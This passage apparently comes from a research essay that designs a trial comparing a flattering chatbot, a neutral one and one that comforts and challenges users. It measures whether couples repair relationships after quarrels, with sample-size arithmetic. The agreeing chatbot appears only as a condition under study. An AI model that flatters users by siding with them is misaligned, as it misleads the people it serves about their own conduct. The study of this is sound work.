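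*CompanionBench* ranked the models almost identically in Chinese and English, with a correlation of 0.951. The same three models did the judging in both languages, so this is weak evidence that one standard of directness suits both groups of speakers. A better test would have people in several countries rate the same carefully translated challenge and say whether they would accept it from a friend.

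### What a trial of outcomes would need

A trial could assign people to three versions of one chatbot: one that agrees with them, one that stays neutral, and one that comforts them, asks about the other person and challenges them when warranted. Comparing the last two would show whether active challenge helps more than removing flattery alone. A fourth group would talk to a friend after a quarrel, and a fifth would do whatever they normally do. Earlier studies largely lack these comparisons.

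Researchers should enrol both partners before a quarrel, since people may be unwilling to invite a partner they have just fallen out with. One partner would use the assigned support, and the other wouldn't know which kind it was. Both would have to consent, because one would be describing the other to a chatbot. Researchers should interview the partners separately beforehand to screen for violence or control, and offer specialist help where they find it.

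Ibrahim and colleagues found small changes in people's satisfaction with their social lives in just three weeks, but some couples might not have a serious quarrel in that time. Three months of use, with a follow-up three months later, would be long enough to see whether most couples make up after several quarrels. It would also show whether people keep using a chatbot that sometimes disagrees with them.

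The main measure should be whether partners repaired their relationship after a quarrel. Within two days, each partner would privately report whether they had talked about it, whether anyone had apologised and for what, and whether either had promised to change something. A few weeks later, both would say whether the promise had been kept. If the woman reports an apology and her boyfriend doesn't remember one, the researchers should record the disagreement rather than rely on her account alone. His report would also let them check the chatbot's description of him against his own account of the quarrel, which existing tests don't allow.

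Some relationships ought to end, so more repair isn't always better. Assessors could read both partners' accounts, without knowing which support the couple received, and judge who, if anyone, owed an apology. The trial should also record whether people blamed themselves for things that weren't their fault, and whether they saw less of their friends.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 50% of couples make up properly after a quarrel in one group and 60% do in another. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of couples needed in each group is:

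n = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

Five groups would need about 1,900 couples, plus more to allow for couples who drop out or never quarrel. That is ambitious but not unrealistic, since the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues had well over a thousand participants. The analysis should keep everyone in their original group, including people who stopped using their chatbot, because a chatbot that challenges its users may drive away those it is meant to help.
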